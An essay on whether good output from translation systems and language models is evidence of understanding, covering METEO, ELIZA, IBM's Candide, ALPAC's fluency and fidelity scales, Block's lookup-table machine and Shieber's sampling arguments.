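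Even the 80% figure measures how many sentences METEO accepted, which may differ from how many it translated correctly. Thouin thought it would be a great improvement if translators could reread the sentences METEO had "successfully" translated (his quotation marks) and correct them where necessary.

Weather forecasts suit a program because they are repetitive. METEO analysed most sentences as a weather condition, or as one condition followed by an expression of change and another condition, as in "Rain changing to snow". The resulting structure represents the weather and is largely independent of the wording, so it could reasonably be called a conceptual representation, although of a very small part of the world. METEO was also useful for a long time. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) found its successors still in use, translating up to 45,000 words a day.

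People have hoped to make translation easier by restricting the subject since the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in 1952. According to Hutchins's *Looking back to 1952*, Victor Oswald of UCLA studied German writing on brain surgery and found that the most common nouns made up about 80% of the nouns in running text, and that a reader who knew 80% of an article's technical words could make sense of it. He therefore proposed small specialist glossaries in which most words would have only one translation. Hutchins adds that few subjects are so self-contained, because most texts cover several fields.

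Bar-Hillel saw a further danger in glossaries. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry papers, a program with a chemistry glossary will give that meaning every time. In the rare case where the author means something else, the translation will be wrong but still make sense, so an editor reading the English may have no reason to suspect an error. Restricting the domain can therefore increase the share of inputs translated correctly while making the remaining errors harder to find.

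### One sentence in a hundred

Even ordinary-looking sentences can require world knowledge. Wilks gave the example "He paddled down the river in a canoe", where "in a canoe" describes how the man travelled. In "He paddled down the river in an unexplored province of Brazil", the last phrase gives the river's location. A program that has only grammatical rules cannot tell the two cases apart, and might interpret the first sentence as saying that the river is in the canoe. To avoid this error, it needs the information that canoes go in rivers. Wilks said that a linguist might call this part of the meaning of "canoe", while an artificial intelligence researcher would call it a fact about the world, and he doubted that there was any clear philosophical difference.

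Bar-Hillel had admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were. Wilks used recent newspapers to argue that even very simple paragraphs require some inference and knowledge, but he did not count cases either.

Suppose one sentence in 100 needs world knowledge, and a tester picks 100 sentences at random. The chance that none of them needs world knowledge is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a program without any could get full marks on more than a third of such tests. The tester would need 299 sentences to have a 95% chance of including at least one that needs world knowledge.

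Larger tests have a different problem. At 20 words a sentence, Bar-Hillel's figure for Russian scientific articles, the Zurich text would have contained about 1,500 sentences. If one in 100 required world knowledge, SYSTRAN could have mistranslated all 15 or so and still got 99% of the text right, and an impressed audience might not have noticed. If the rate was one in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that the text contained none. These calculations assume that such sentences are scattered at random, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of writing, so even a long text of one kind may contain very few.

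Bar-Hillel warned against assuming that a program that has done most of the work has nearly finished. Suppose that a Russian sentence of 20 words contains 12 or 13 with more than one possible translation, which together allow some tens of thousands of English versions. A better program settles all but four of the words, each of which still has three translations. That leaves 3⁴, or 81, versions. The program has eliminated well over 99% of the versions, but about a third of the ambiguous words remain unsettled. (Bar-Hillel thought that leaving only four was optimistic, and estimated that at least five or six would remain.)

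Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he credited to William Bull and two co-authors. The fallacy is to think that once a program has solved 80% of a problem, the remaining 20% will take only a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected it to take many times that effort, and a few per cent never to be solved. The warning about effort is reasonable, because researchers tend to solve the easy cases first. The claim that some cases will never be solved does not follow from that warning, and depends on his separate argument about the pen.

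By the 1990s many people were using machine translation with apparent benefit, although nobody had produced a fully automatic system of indisputably high quality. Wilks and Church (1996), in *Statistical versus knowledge based machine translation*, thought this use was inconsistent with the claim, made by some, that machine translation was impossible. It does rule out the claim that no machine translation can work, but it is compatible with Bar-Hillel's claim, since readers can benefit from a system that is usually right even if no system can match a good translator on every sentence.

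### Programs that always have a reply

A language system can respond to every input without analyzing it. ELIZA, a conversation program written at MIT, shows how easily a designer can guarantee this coverage. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the program's rules in detail so that readers would see how little it did to produce its replies.

The program searches what the user has typed for keywords, some of which take precedence over others. Each keyword comes with templates for dividing the sentence. One template for "you" is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. It divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule puts the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". This works without any information about what "hate" means, because the rule would put any words in that position into the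 same slot. A similar rule that turned "I am very unhappy" into "How long have you been very unhappy?" would also turn "I am a twin" into "How long have you been a twin?"

If a template does not fit, ELIZA tries the next. The last template for "you" requires only that the word appear somewhere in the input, so it always fits once the program has found that keyword. If there is no keyword, ELIZA makes a remark without any specific content or one based on an earlier input. Together, these rules produce a reply to every input. A table that stored a reply for every possible input would also have full response coverage.

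Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. He chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Such a reply is also hard to call wrong, so the role removes most of the difference between response coverage and correct coverage.

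Weizenbaum wrote about the program's users in a second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, published the following year. He told them to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist, and found that the replies quickly got worse when users stepped out of the role. His secretary had watched him develop the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well DOCTOR maintained the illusion of understanding. It is a single anecdote and has other explanations, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. But he was surely right that users supplied much of the sense themselves. Almost every reply in his sample conversation responds only to the sentence just before it, so readers supply nearly all the continuity they see in it.

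A language model also has a reply for every text it can read, because its final step gives every token a probability. The model computes a score z for each token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 produce the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The software can therefore always choose a token, whatever the scores are.

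A model's response coverage is therefore not evidence for or against understanding. The formula would guarantee coverage even if the scores were random, and it is the same however the model arrives at the scores.

### When a system declines to answer

METEO took the opposite approach to ELIZA. If a word was missing from its dictionary, or a construction was ambiguous or beyond its grammar, it passed the sentence to a human translator without attempting a partial translation or offering alternatives. Weizenbaum, too, came to think that a program should reveal its failures to understand. DOCTOR concealed them to keep the conversation going, which he wrote could serve as an occasional tactic but not as a universal strategy.

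A designer can build in refusals as easily as replies, so a refusal is not better evidence of understanding than an answer, even though people who understand a subject often know where their knowledge runs out. Weizenbaum's next version of ELIZA could do arithmetic and accept new vocabulary, and in his sample session the user taught it some German. When the user then typed "wieviel is x quadrat", meaning "what is x squared", the program replied that it did not understand. The user had left the "t" off "ist", and the program gave the answer, 900, once the user corrected the spelling. Most German speakers would not have needed the correction. METEO also rejected mistyped sentences that a human reader could have understood.

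A system's refusals are informative only if it refuses more often when it would otherwise have been wrong. Suppose two systems would each get 75 out of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all, but each may decline 20. The first declines at random, so on average it gets 20 of its remaining 80 answers wrong, an error rate of 25%. The second declines 20 questions that it would have got wrong, which leaves five errors in 80 answers, or about 6%. Both have the same response coverage, but only the second system's refusals help the user identify questions it would have got wrong. Similarly, a user can rely on a chatbot's statement that it is unsure only if the chatbot is wrong more often when it says so.

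Even the second system might not understand the questions. Systems often make errors when the wording is unfamiliar, and a program can detect unfamiliar wording by counting. The filter for improbable input that Liberman suggested for Google Translate would have stopped the dog prophecy this way. A system that refuses every question makes no errors, so refusals are weak evidence of understanding unless the system also answers difficult questions correctly.

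Refusals and requests for clarification are more informative when the wording is ordinary and only the situation is in doubt. In his session with the new ELIZA, Weizenbaum gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area. The program had formulas for circles and spheres but no record of what a ball was, so it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, when he said no, as a sphere. The question shows that the program lacked a fact that children know, and that it needed this fact to choose a formula. Later, after he had told it that a globe was a sphere, it gave the area of a globe without asking.

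The sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" would allow a similar test of a translation system. A system that asked whose proposal it was would have detected a real ambiguity. A shallow rule could produce the same question whenever "his" follows two men's names. But it would also produce the question if the previous sentence were "Mohan had been waiting for news of his proposal", when few readers would need to ask.

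## Fluency, and how it comes apart from correct content

People who cannot read the source text must judge a translation mostly by its fluency. Whether they can rely on fluency depends on how closely it correlates with adequacy.

### The ALPAC scales

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) issued the 1966 report that preceded the decline in American funding. Hutchins (1996) considers that some of the report's twenty appendices had as much impact as the report itself, particularly one by the psychologist John B. Carroll. In that appendix, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) proposed scoring a translation separately for *intelligibility*, which is close to fluency, and *fidelity*, which is close to adequacy.

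Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and chose 144 sentences at random. His raters scored intelligibility from 1 to 9 without looking at the original. To measure fidelity, he had raters get what meaning they could from the translated sentence, then read the original and score how much it added. A 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed that meaning, so a high score indicated a bad translation. Half of the 36 raters could read scientific Russian. The others were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and read a careful English version in place of the original.

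Carroll regarded intelligibility and fidelity as independent in principle, because a translation can be perfectly clear and still inaccurate. In practice they were almost perfectly correlated. The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Their fidelity ratings separated the six translations in the same way and to the same extent. The two scales gave different information about only a few sentences.

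Part of this correlation comes from the method. If a reader can't understand a translated sentence, he will learn a great deal from the original, so the sentence almost has to score badly for fidelity. A clear sentence could also score badly, but few did, probably because the machines of the time made mistakes that were easy to see. Carroll's description of the middle of the intelligibility scale, where the machine translations fell, mentions untranslated words and "grotesque syntactic arrangement". The correlation held for those six translations, but it could weaken for a machine with a separate way of making its output read well.

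### A component that supplies fluency

IBM built such a machine about twenty years later. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) revived Weaver's idea of treating translation as a statistical problem. They thought earlier researchers had abandoned it because they lacked computing power and machine-readable text, rather than because of the theoretical objections they gave at the time. The team extracted about three million pairs of sentences from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which publishes them in English and French.

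The system, later called Candide, translates French into English by pretending that the French sentence *f* began as an English sentence *e* and became garbled on the way. Its task is to find the most probable original. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and choose the *e* with the highest P(e) × P(f | e).

P(f | e), the translation model, is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. It combines the probabilities that one word translates as another, that an English word produces no French words or several, and that words change position. The team first assumed that every French word was an equally probable translation of every English word. The program then estimated how the words in each sentence pair might be linked, recounted the translations using those estimates as weights, and repeated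 the process. In an early experiment with 40,000 sentence pairs, it calculated that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and that the most probable translation of "hear" is *bravo*. The second result arose because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

The language model, P(e), gives the probability of the English sentence by itself. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, trained it only on English text. Its main version was a *trigram* model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. It assigns higher probability to good English, without access to the French.

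The division of labour can produce a fluent mistake. For example, a news report about an accident at a zoo might contain the sentence *Le lion a mangé l'avocat*. *Avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and the correct translation here is "The lion ate the lawyer". The figures in this table are invented, and the two candidates are assumed to be equal in every other respect.

| Candidate | Language model: last word after "ate the" | Translation model: *avocat* given that word | Product |
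|---|---|---|---|
| The lion ate the lawyer | 0.00001 | 0.6 | 0.000006 |
| The lion ate the avocado | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.00006 |

The translation model scores "lawyer" twice as high as "avocado", but the language model scores "avocado" twenty times as high as "lawyer", so the wrong sentence gets ten times the combined score. The word "lion" does not correct this, because it falls outside the two-word window. Most human judges would also give both sentences full marks for English, so a reader without the French source could suspect the error only because a lion eating an avocado is strange.

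The same figures give "Marie ate the avocado" for the source *Marie a mangé l'avocat*, which is probably right. What people usually write about eating is a fair guide to what they eat, so a preference for common English often also favours the correct meaning.

Brown and colleagues measured how well this preference could order words without a source text. They cut English sentences of up to ten words into single words and had the language model put them in the most probable order. Of 38 sentences, the model restored 24 exactly and another eight with their meaning intact, a total of 84%. The other six were garbage, such as "In our missions research organization has two", from a sentence about an organisation whose research has two missions.

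If a translation system has already found the right English words, a good model of English can recover the meaning of most short sentences by putting those words in order. It cannot do so when the same words make two sensible sentences, as in Bar-Hillel's pair about the pen and the inkstand, because it returns the same order for both. The full system would be less prone to this error because its translation model also takes account of the positions of the French words.

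In later versions of Candide, Berger and colleagues added a grammar that could link distant words. They also let the translations of the 2,000 most common English words depend on context, so that "run" could be translated differently in "run a program" and "run a race". They found that only 5% of the system's errors were search errors, in which the program failed to find the sentence with the highest product. In the other 95%, the formula was at fault because it did not give the highest product to a competent human translation, but the figure doesn't show which of the two components was responsible.

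In a more extreme case, the source gives the translation model no useful information, so P(f | e) is about the same for every candidate and the system chooses the most probable English sentence. Neural systems do not multiply two separate components in this way, so the formula explains Google's dog prophecy only by analogy, although Rush gave a similar explanation. The partly detached passages that *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* found in translations by language models may be a milder case, in which the source constrains some phrases and the model fills in the rest with words that usually come next.

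### Candide against SYSTRAN

In the early 1990s the American defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA) funded Candide and two other systems and needed a way to compare them. At first, a panel of professional translators graded the output on a government scale designed for human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* why the agency abandoned this method. It was hard to find enough experts for a week's work, the panel had great difficulty agreeing, and the machines made so many unfamiliar kinds of error that the evaluators had to alter the scale.

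The replacement returned to Carroll's distinction and did not need translators as judges. In the 1993 test, described in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994), eleven native English speakers first scored each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for how well formed it was. To judge adequacy, they read an expert translation divided into fragments of 5 to 20 words and scored how much of each fragment's meaning was present in the machine translation. The French part of the test had 22 articles, most about company mergers and the rest general news.

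SYSTRAN took part as a benchmark. Berger and colleagues reported these scores, in which 1 is the maximum:

| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| SYSTRAN | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

In both years, Candide's output was more fluent, but SYSTRAN's was more adequate, meaning that it conveyed more of the French. Anyone who had chosen between them by reading only the English would have picked Candide. The 1993 fluency gap was small, about a fifth of a point on the judges' five-point scale, while the adequacy gap was over a third of a point.

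In a third test in 1993, the judges answered comprehension questions using only the translation. According to White and O'Connell, they got 81% right with SYSTRAN's output and 73% with Candide's, although Candide's English was better.

The pattern fits Candide's design, since one of its two components only improved the English. But in January 1994 ARPA invited more commercial systems, and White and colleagues reported that one of them, XLT, beat Candide on fluency, adequacy and comprehension. The pattern is therefore not a general rule about statistical systems. Fluency and adequacy can still rise together across all the systems in such a test. The reversal between Candide and SYSTRAN shows only that the correlation is too loose for fluency to indicate which of two fairly close systems is more adequate.

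In Wilks and Church, Wilks used the correlation to explain why Candide had done so well so quickly. He argued that IBM had modelled intelligible English, and that this had "dragged" a good deal of fidelity along with it. The experiment with cut-up sentences supports him, since it shows fluency recovering meaning, but only from words that were already correct. When the translation model supplies the wrong words or leaves one out, a better language model can only make the incorrect translation more fluent.

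### Wilks's French Room

The IBM team that built the translation system Candide took pride in not even needing French speakers. Wilks therefore compared their position to that of the man in Searle's room in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), and called it a French Room, or machine translation "without a glimmering of understanding". Candide is a clear case of a shallow method, since only the words in it stand for lions, lawyers or parliaments.

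According to Wilks, pure statistics "topped out" at around 40% of sentences translated acceptably, and IBM then added linguistic information to do better. Later versions of Candide replaced inflected verbs with infinitives and tense markers, and rearranged English phrases to resemble French ones. For example, "my aunt's pen" became something like "the pen of my aunt". Wilks compared the statistics to the stone in the folk tale where a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and persuades the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour.

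IBM's internal tests show the improvement but do not separate its causes. Berger and colleagues gave the system 100 parliamentary sentences of at most 15 words, and it translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. These were short sentences of the kind it had trained on, so the figures are not directly comparable with Wilks's 40%.

If Wilks was right in his stone soup argument, counting words was not enough for good translation at the time, but that doesn't show that the system had come any closer to understanding. A program can use French and English grammar to mark tense and rearrange phrases without representing what a sentence is about. Church found the argument over statistics and linguistics tiresome, and said in Wilks and Church that neither approach had made much progress towards Bar-Hillel's goal.

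Wilks thought, for several reasons, that purely statistical methods had a natural ceiling. One was that extending the language model's window from three words to four would have required too much computing, yet every language has connections that span longer distances. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Sergei Nirenburg, a news report about an attack on the Pope that refers to the same man as "a Spanish priest", "a man armed with a bayonet" and "the Spaniard", among other phrases. A translator needs to know that these phrases refer to one man, because a word-for-word translation of "the Spaniard" would be wrong in a Spanish newspaper. Data would also have been a problem, since 54 million of the roughly 75 million different three-word sequences that Berger and colleagues counted in their training text occurred only once.

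Wilks also gave a weaker reason, based on the redundancy of English. In experiments from the 1950s, people guessing a sentence word by word needed to be told only about half the words. Wilks suggested that statistical methods might exploit redundancy up to about that limit, which would explain why IBM translated 40–50% of sentences correctly. But the share of words a person can guess is a different quantity from the share of sentences a machine can translate, and he gave no reason to connect them.

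He also argued that few languages had anything like the Canadian debates, and that building such a collection by hand would completely change the economics. This worry has held up better than his others. Scarce training text may be why the small OpenAI model that Bansal and colleagues tested gave usable translations for so few of their priority languages, though their scores do not establish this.

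Wilks argued that even if statistical methods were enough for translation, they would not be enough for related tasks. "We cannot really imagine doing summarization or question answering" that way, he wrote. He had made the same point a year earlier in *Corpora and Machine Translation* (1993). Language models trained to predict the next word now do both, with no hand-written grammar or store of facts. Wilks was also wrong that no practical system could use more than the previous two words. He assumed that a longer window meant counting longer sequences, nearly all of which would never recur. A language model computes with vectors instead, so it can use a long passage that was not in its training data.

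Whether his main claim also failed depends on what "purely statistical" means. If it means learned from text without hand-built rules, he was wrong about summaries and answers. But he also held that these tasks need representations, and a system might develop those in training without anyone building them in. He raised a similar possibility when he asked whether future systems would start from statistics and induce symbolic structures. The success of language models doesn't settle whether they develop such representations, because good summaries and answers don't show how a model produced them.

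Wilks had also conceded the most important point, that any phenomenon in language will leave statistical traces if the collection of text is large enough. He considered this a truism that would never lead to a practical method, and joked that generating whole novels would be trivial if a program could use word sequences 75,000 words long.

### Judging translations by language models

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares the leading systems every year. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites its recent reports. In the 2023 report's subtitle, the organisers described large language models as "here but not quite there yet". In the 2024 subtitle, they wrote that the era of such models had arrived but machine translation was "not solved yet". The 2025 subtitle is "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets".

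These subtitles contain no error rates, but the last one points to a problem with using translations as evidence of understanding. When every system does well on the usual texts, high scores no longer distinguish one method from another, so harder texts are needed. A method can succeed on an easy text without whatever the harder texts require.

Judging translations reliably is also difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared detailed assessments of translations by human annotators and language models. On some tasks, a model agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other, but agreement between humans was often low, and it varied with the marking scheme, the languages and the subject.

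Carroll's raters, by contrast, had differed relatively little, perhaps partly because his translations ranged from nearly perfect to barely intelligible. Two judges who each err by half a point will agree on which of two translations is better if the real difference is three points, but will often disagree if it is a quarter of a point. As systems become uniformly fluent, most of the remaining differences concern adequacy, and finding them requires comparing each sentence closely with the source. A model used as a judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. If both choose the more common reading of a sentence where that reading is wrong, the judge will accept the mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

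### Formal and functional competence

In 2023 Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguished two kinds of linguistic ability, which extends the distinction between fluency and adequacy in outputs. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. *Functional linguistic competence* covers the other abilities people need to use language in the world. They listed four: reasoning, knowledge of facts and objects, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and working out what other people know and intend.

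The researchers base their distinction between formal and functional language skill on evidence from neuroscience. This evidence indicates that people process the forms of language with specialised brain machinery that does not carry out other kinds of thinking. The language models of the time were impressive at formal skill but failed many tests of functional skill. The researchers concluded that such models were good candidates for a theory of formal skill, and that using language in real life would require further capacities, which developers might build in or a model might develop.

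Both candidate translations in the lion and lawyer example are grammatical, so formal competence is not enough to choose between them. Someone who keeps track of the situation, with a lion loose in a zoo, chooses correctly. Most sentences are less demanding. A system can translate *robe noire* as "black dress" using only vocabulary and word order, so an adequate translation is evidence of functional competence only when the sentence requires that competence.

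One objection is that fluency and thought need not be separate in a machine just because they are separate in people. A model learns grammar and facts from the same text with the same training objective, and the group accepted that patterns of word use contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model trained on text in which "Austin" regularly follows "the capital of Texas is" learns a fact and a habit of wording at once. The brain evidence undermines a direct inference from fluency to thought by showing that the two can be separate, but it does not show that they are separate in a language model.

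Another objection is that a model's occasional errors show that it is unreliable, and only a consistent pattern of errors would suggest that it lacks an ability. People who are tired or drunk make mistakes in reasoning, and nobody concludes that they are unable to reason. The failures were also good evidence only about the particular models tested in 2023, and the tests need repeating before anyone applies the results to later models.

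### Explanations that sound right

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether a system's explanations are better evidence of understanding than its answers. The study used two technical tasks in which a machine, not a human judge, determines whether an action has worked. In one, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that turns code into a form the processor can run. In the other, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains. Each trial had ten rounds, and in each the model had to state a hypothesis and choose an action.

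Chacón Sartori scored actions and explanations separately. An action succeeded if it improved the result, and an explanation counted as *grounded* if the measurements changed as the hypothesis predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Grounded explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one of the compiler trials, the model explained that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.17%, so the speedup must have come from something else. In a tuning trial, by contrast, the model correctly identified a change of training method as the source of instability, but then applied a remedy that left the network's error 52% higher.

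Chacón Sartori suggests that because little of what happens inside a processor can be observed, the model relied on rules of thumb from its training text. These rules often work even when the reason given is wrong. Training a neural network produces direct measurements, which make problems easier to diagnose but don't show which remedy to use. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of possible actions, and he presents this as a possible explanation that needs further testing.

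Chacón Sartori did not measure how coherent the model's explanations were. He treated coherence as constant because the required format forced the model to link each observation to a hypothesis and an action. The results therefore cannot show that more coherent explanations are less reliable. But explanations in the same orderly form were right 41% of the time in one task and 90% in the other, so a reader could not have told from the form alone which to believe. The 90% may be inflated because the model could see the kinds of measurement used in the scoring.

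People also give plausible explanations that are wrong. Chacón Sartori cites 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not reflect how they had made them. Similarly, many cooks know that searing a steak improves it but wrongly explain that this seals in the juices. The error shows that they misunderstand one thing about meat, but few people would conclude that they understand nothing about cooking.

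## When good output is evidence of understanding

A shallow method can produce almost any single good answer, so the case for machine understanding has to rest on the whole range of a system's answers. In outline, the argument is:

1. The system answers well across an open-ended range of inputs.
2. Understanding would explain this.
3. No rival explains it as well.
4. So the system probably understands.

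Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms reasons the same way, and can be wrong even if every observation is accurate, because another disease may fit the symptoms better. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes an early exchange about applying this reasoning to computers. In 1976 James Moor argued that passing for a person in conversation would be good evidence that a machine thinks. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. But a program that understood would also be following a procedure, so this isn't an alternative to understanding. A competing explanation has to describe a procedure that gives good answers without understanding.

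### Judging a whole range from a sample

Testers can't check every answer in an open-ended range, so they take a sample. The best-known way to do this is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2026) recounts in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing likened a version of the test to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

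The test samples from a very wide range of inputs because the judge may raise any topic. Shieber calculated how much such a sample can show. Suppose a system counts as having general conversational ability if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs. A tester draws *k* inputs at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. A system without the ability then has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of passing. This upper bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and falls exponentially as the sample grows.

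The calculation holds only if the tester chooses at random. Someone who steers the conversation towards topics the programmers have prepared can produce an impressive transcript that isn't evidence of general ability. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo", and warns that only the person asking the questions can be sure that a demonstration isn't one. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A chatbot may pass with a casual user and fail with an expert who is looking for weaknesses. Rapaport therefore thinks it is better to ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges than whether language models have passed "the" Turing test.

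Testers can therefore establish that a system answers well across a wide range, at least for a range they have specified. But a random sample is a poor way to find out *why* it does, because if sentences that need knowledge of the world are rare, the sample will contain hardly any of them.

### How much a correct answer counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

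The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a system with understanding would get each item on a test right with a probability of 0.95, since even people who understand a subject make slips. A shallow method would get each item right with a probability of 0.5. If a system answers ten independent items correctly, the ratio is

(0.95 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 613

so the result is about 600 times as probable if the system understands. Now suppose that the items are easier for a shallow method, which gets each one right with a probability of 0.9. The same perfect score gives (0.95 / 0.9)¹⁰, or about 1.7.

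| Shallow method's chance on each item | Ratio for 10 out of 10 | Ratio for 9 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 613 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With these ratios, someone who starts at odds of 100 to 1 against understanding should move to about 6 to 1 in favour after a perfect score on the harder test, but only to about 58 to 1 against after a perfect score on the easier one. A score of nine out of ten on the easier test counts slightly against understanding, because a shallow method is twice as likely to get any given item wrong, so the one error outweighs the nine correct answers.

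Adding more items makes up for this only slowly. A perfect score on 100 of the easier items gives a ratio of about 223, which is still lower than the ratio from a perfect score on ten of the harder ones. The choice of items therefore matters more than their number. Adding items doesn't help at all if both explanations predict the same result. A language model returns some text for every input whether or not it understands, so the fact that it always responds gives a ratio of 1, or very close to it, however many inputs are tested.

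The items also have to be independent. If ten questions are rewordings of one question, a shallow method that happens to have the answer stored will get all of them right. When a system can only get all ten right or all ten wrong, a perfect score gives a ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, instead of 613.

The shallow method's score is hard to estimate because some shallow methods are much better than others. Comparison with a weak one, such as counting single words, will make almost any modern system appear to understand. A fair comparison uses the strongest shallow method that could plausibly have produced the output.

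The figure of 0.95 is also open to question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a language model may contain the right machinery for a task and still give a wrong answer, because it doesn't activate that machinery or because less reliable machinery outweighs it. A system with such patchy understanding might score only 0.7 on the harder items, so ten correct answers would give a ratio of about 29. Mistakes would also be weaker evidence against understanding than they are in a person.

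### A machine with a reply to everything

The most extreme shallow alternative to understanding is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers set a maximum conversation length, such as an hour. They then list every conversation two parties could type in that time in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

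When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types another sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. The list is built so that the machine always has a sensible reply.

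Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark it produced. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves on both boards are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability at chess.

Block used the machine to refute the theory that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This is the strongest form of ability-based account, because it covers what a system *would* say to inputs that nobody has tried. The machine has this capacity, so if it is not intelligent, the theory is false. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He thought Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent, and his argument excludes only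 certain processes, such as searching a list of ready-made conversations.

The machine is also a problem for the inference from good output to understanding. It would do as well as Aunt Bertha on any item a tester could devise, so the likelihood ratio would never rise above 1. The only way to rule it out by evidence is to show that the system being tested could not be such a machine, which is why the machine's size matters.

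### How big the table would be

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. That covers only the judge's first message. Most of these strings are gibberish, but a judge can type gibberish, and a person would respond to it.

The table would still be too large to build if it left out the gibberish. Block cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

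Dennett refused to take such a table seriously because it would be larger than the visible universe and would have to be searchable at speeds far beyond that of light. Shieber calculated how long a conversation must be to rule it out. He divided the universe into the smallest regions that could store one bit of information according to quantum theory, which gave an upper limit of 10¹⁸⁴ bits of storage, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit per character because much of it is predictable. A passage of about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, can therefore take roughly 2⁶⁷⁰ plausible forms, more than the 10²⁰⁰ limit.

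The result depends little on the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation would still need to be only about 800 words long. Shieber also needed his sampling argument, because a machine could easily store replies for the one conversation a judge has with it. Only the inference from that sample to the rest of the range shows that the machine would need so much storage.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead argues that, because the table is finite, no theorem about what computers can compute in principle prevents a machine from passing the test. Any obstacle would have to be the time or storage required, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation if the machine uses a table. It might grow exponentially for every other method too, but nobody has compelling evidence that it does.

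Block anticipated the objection about size and replied that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. That is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, but it doesn't answer someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence. Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable and claims only that a machine that passes enough tests is almost certainly not of that kind. He adds that some other argument against the Turing test might still succeed.

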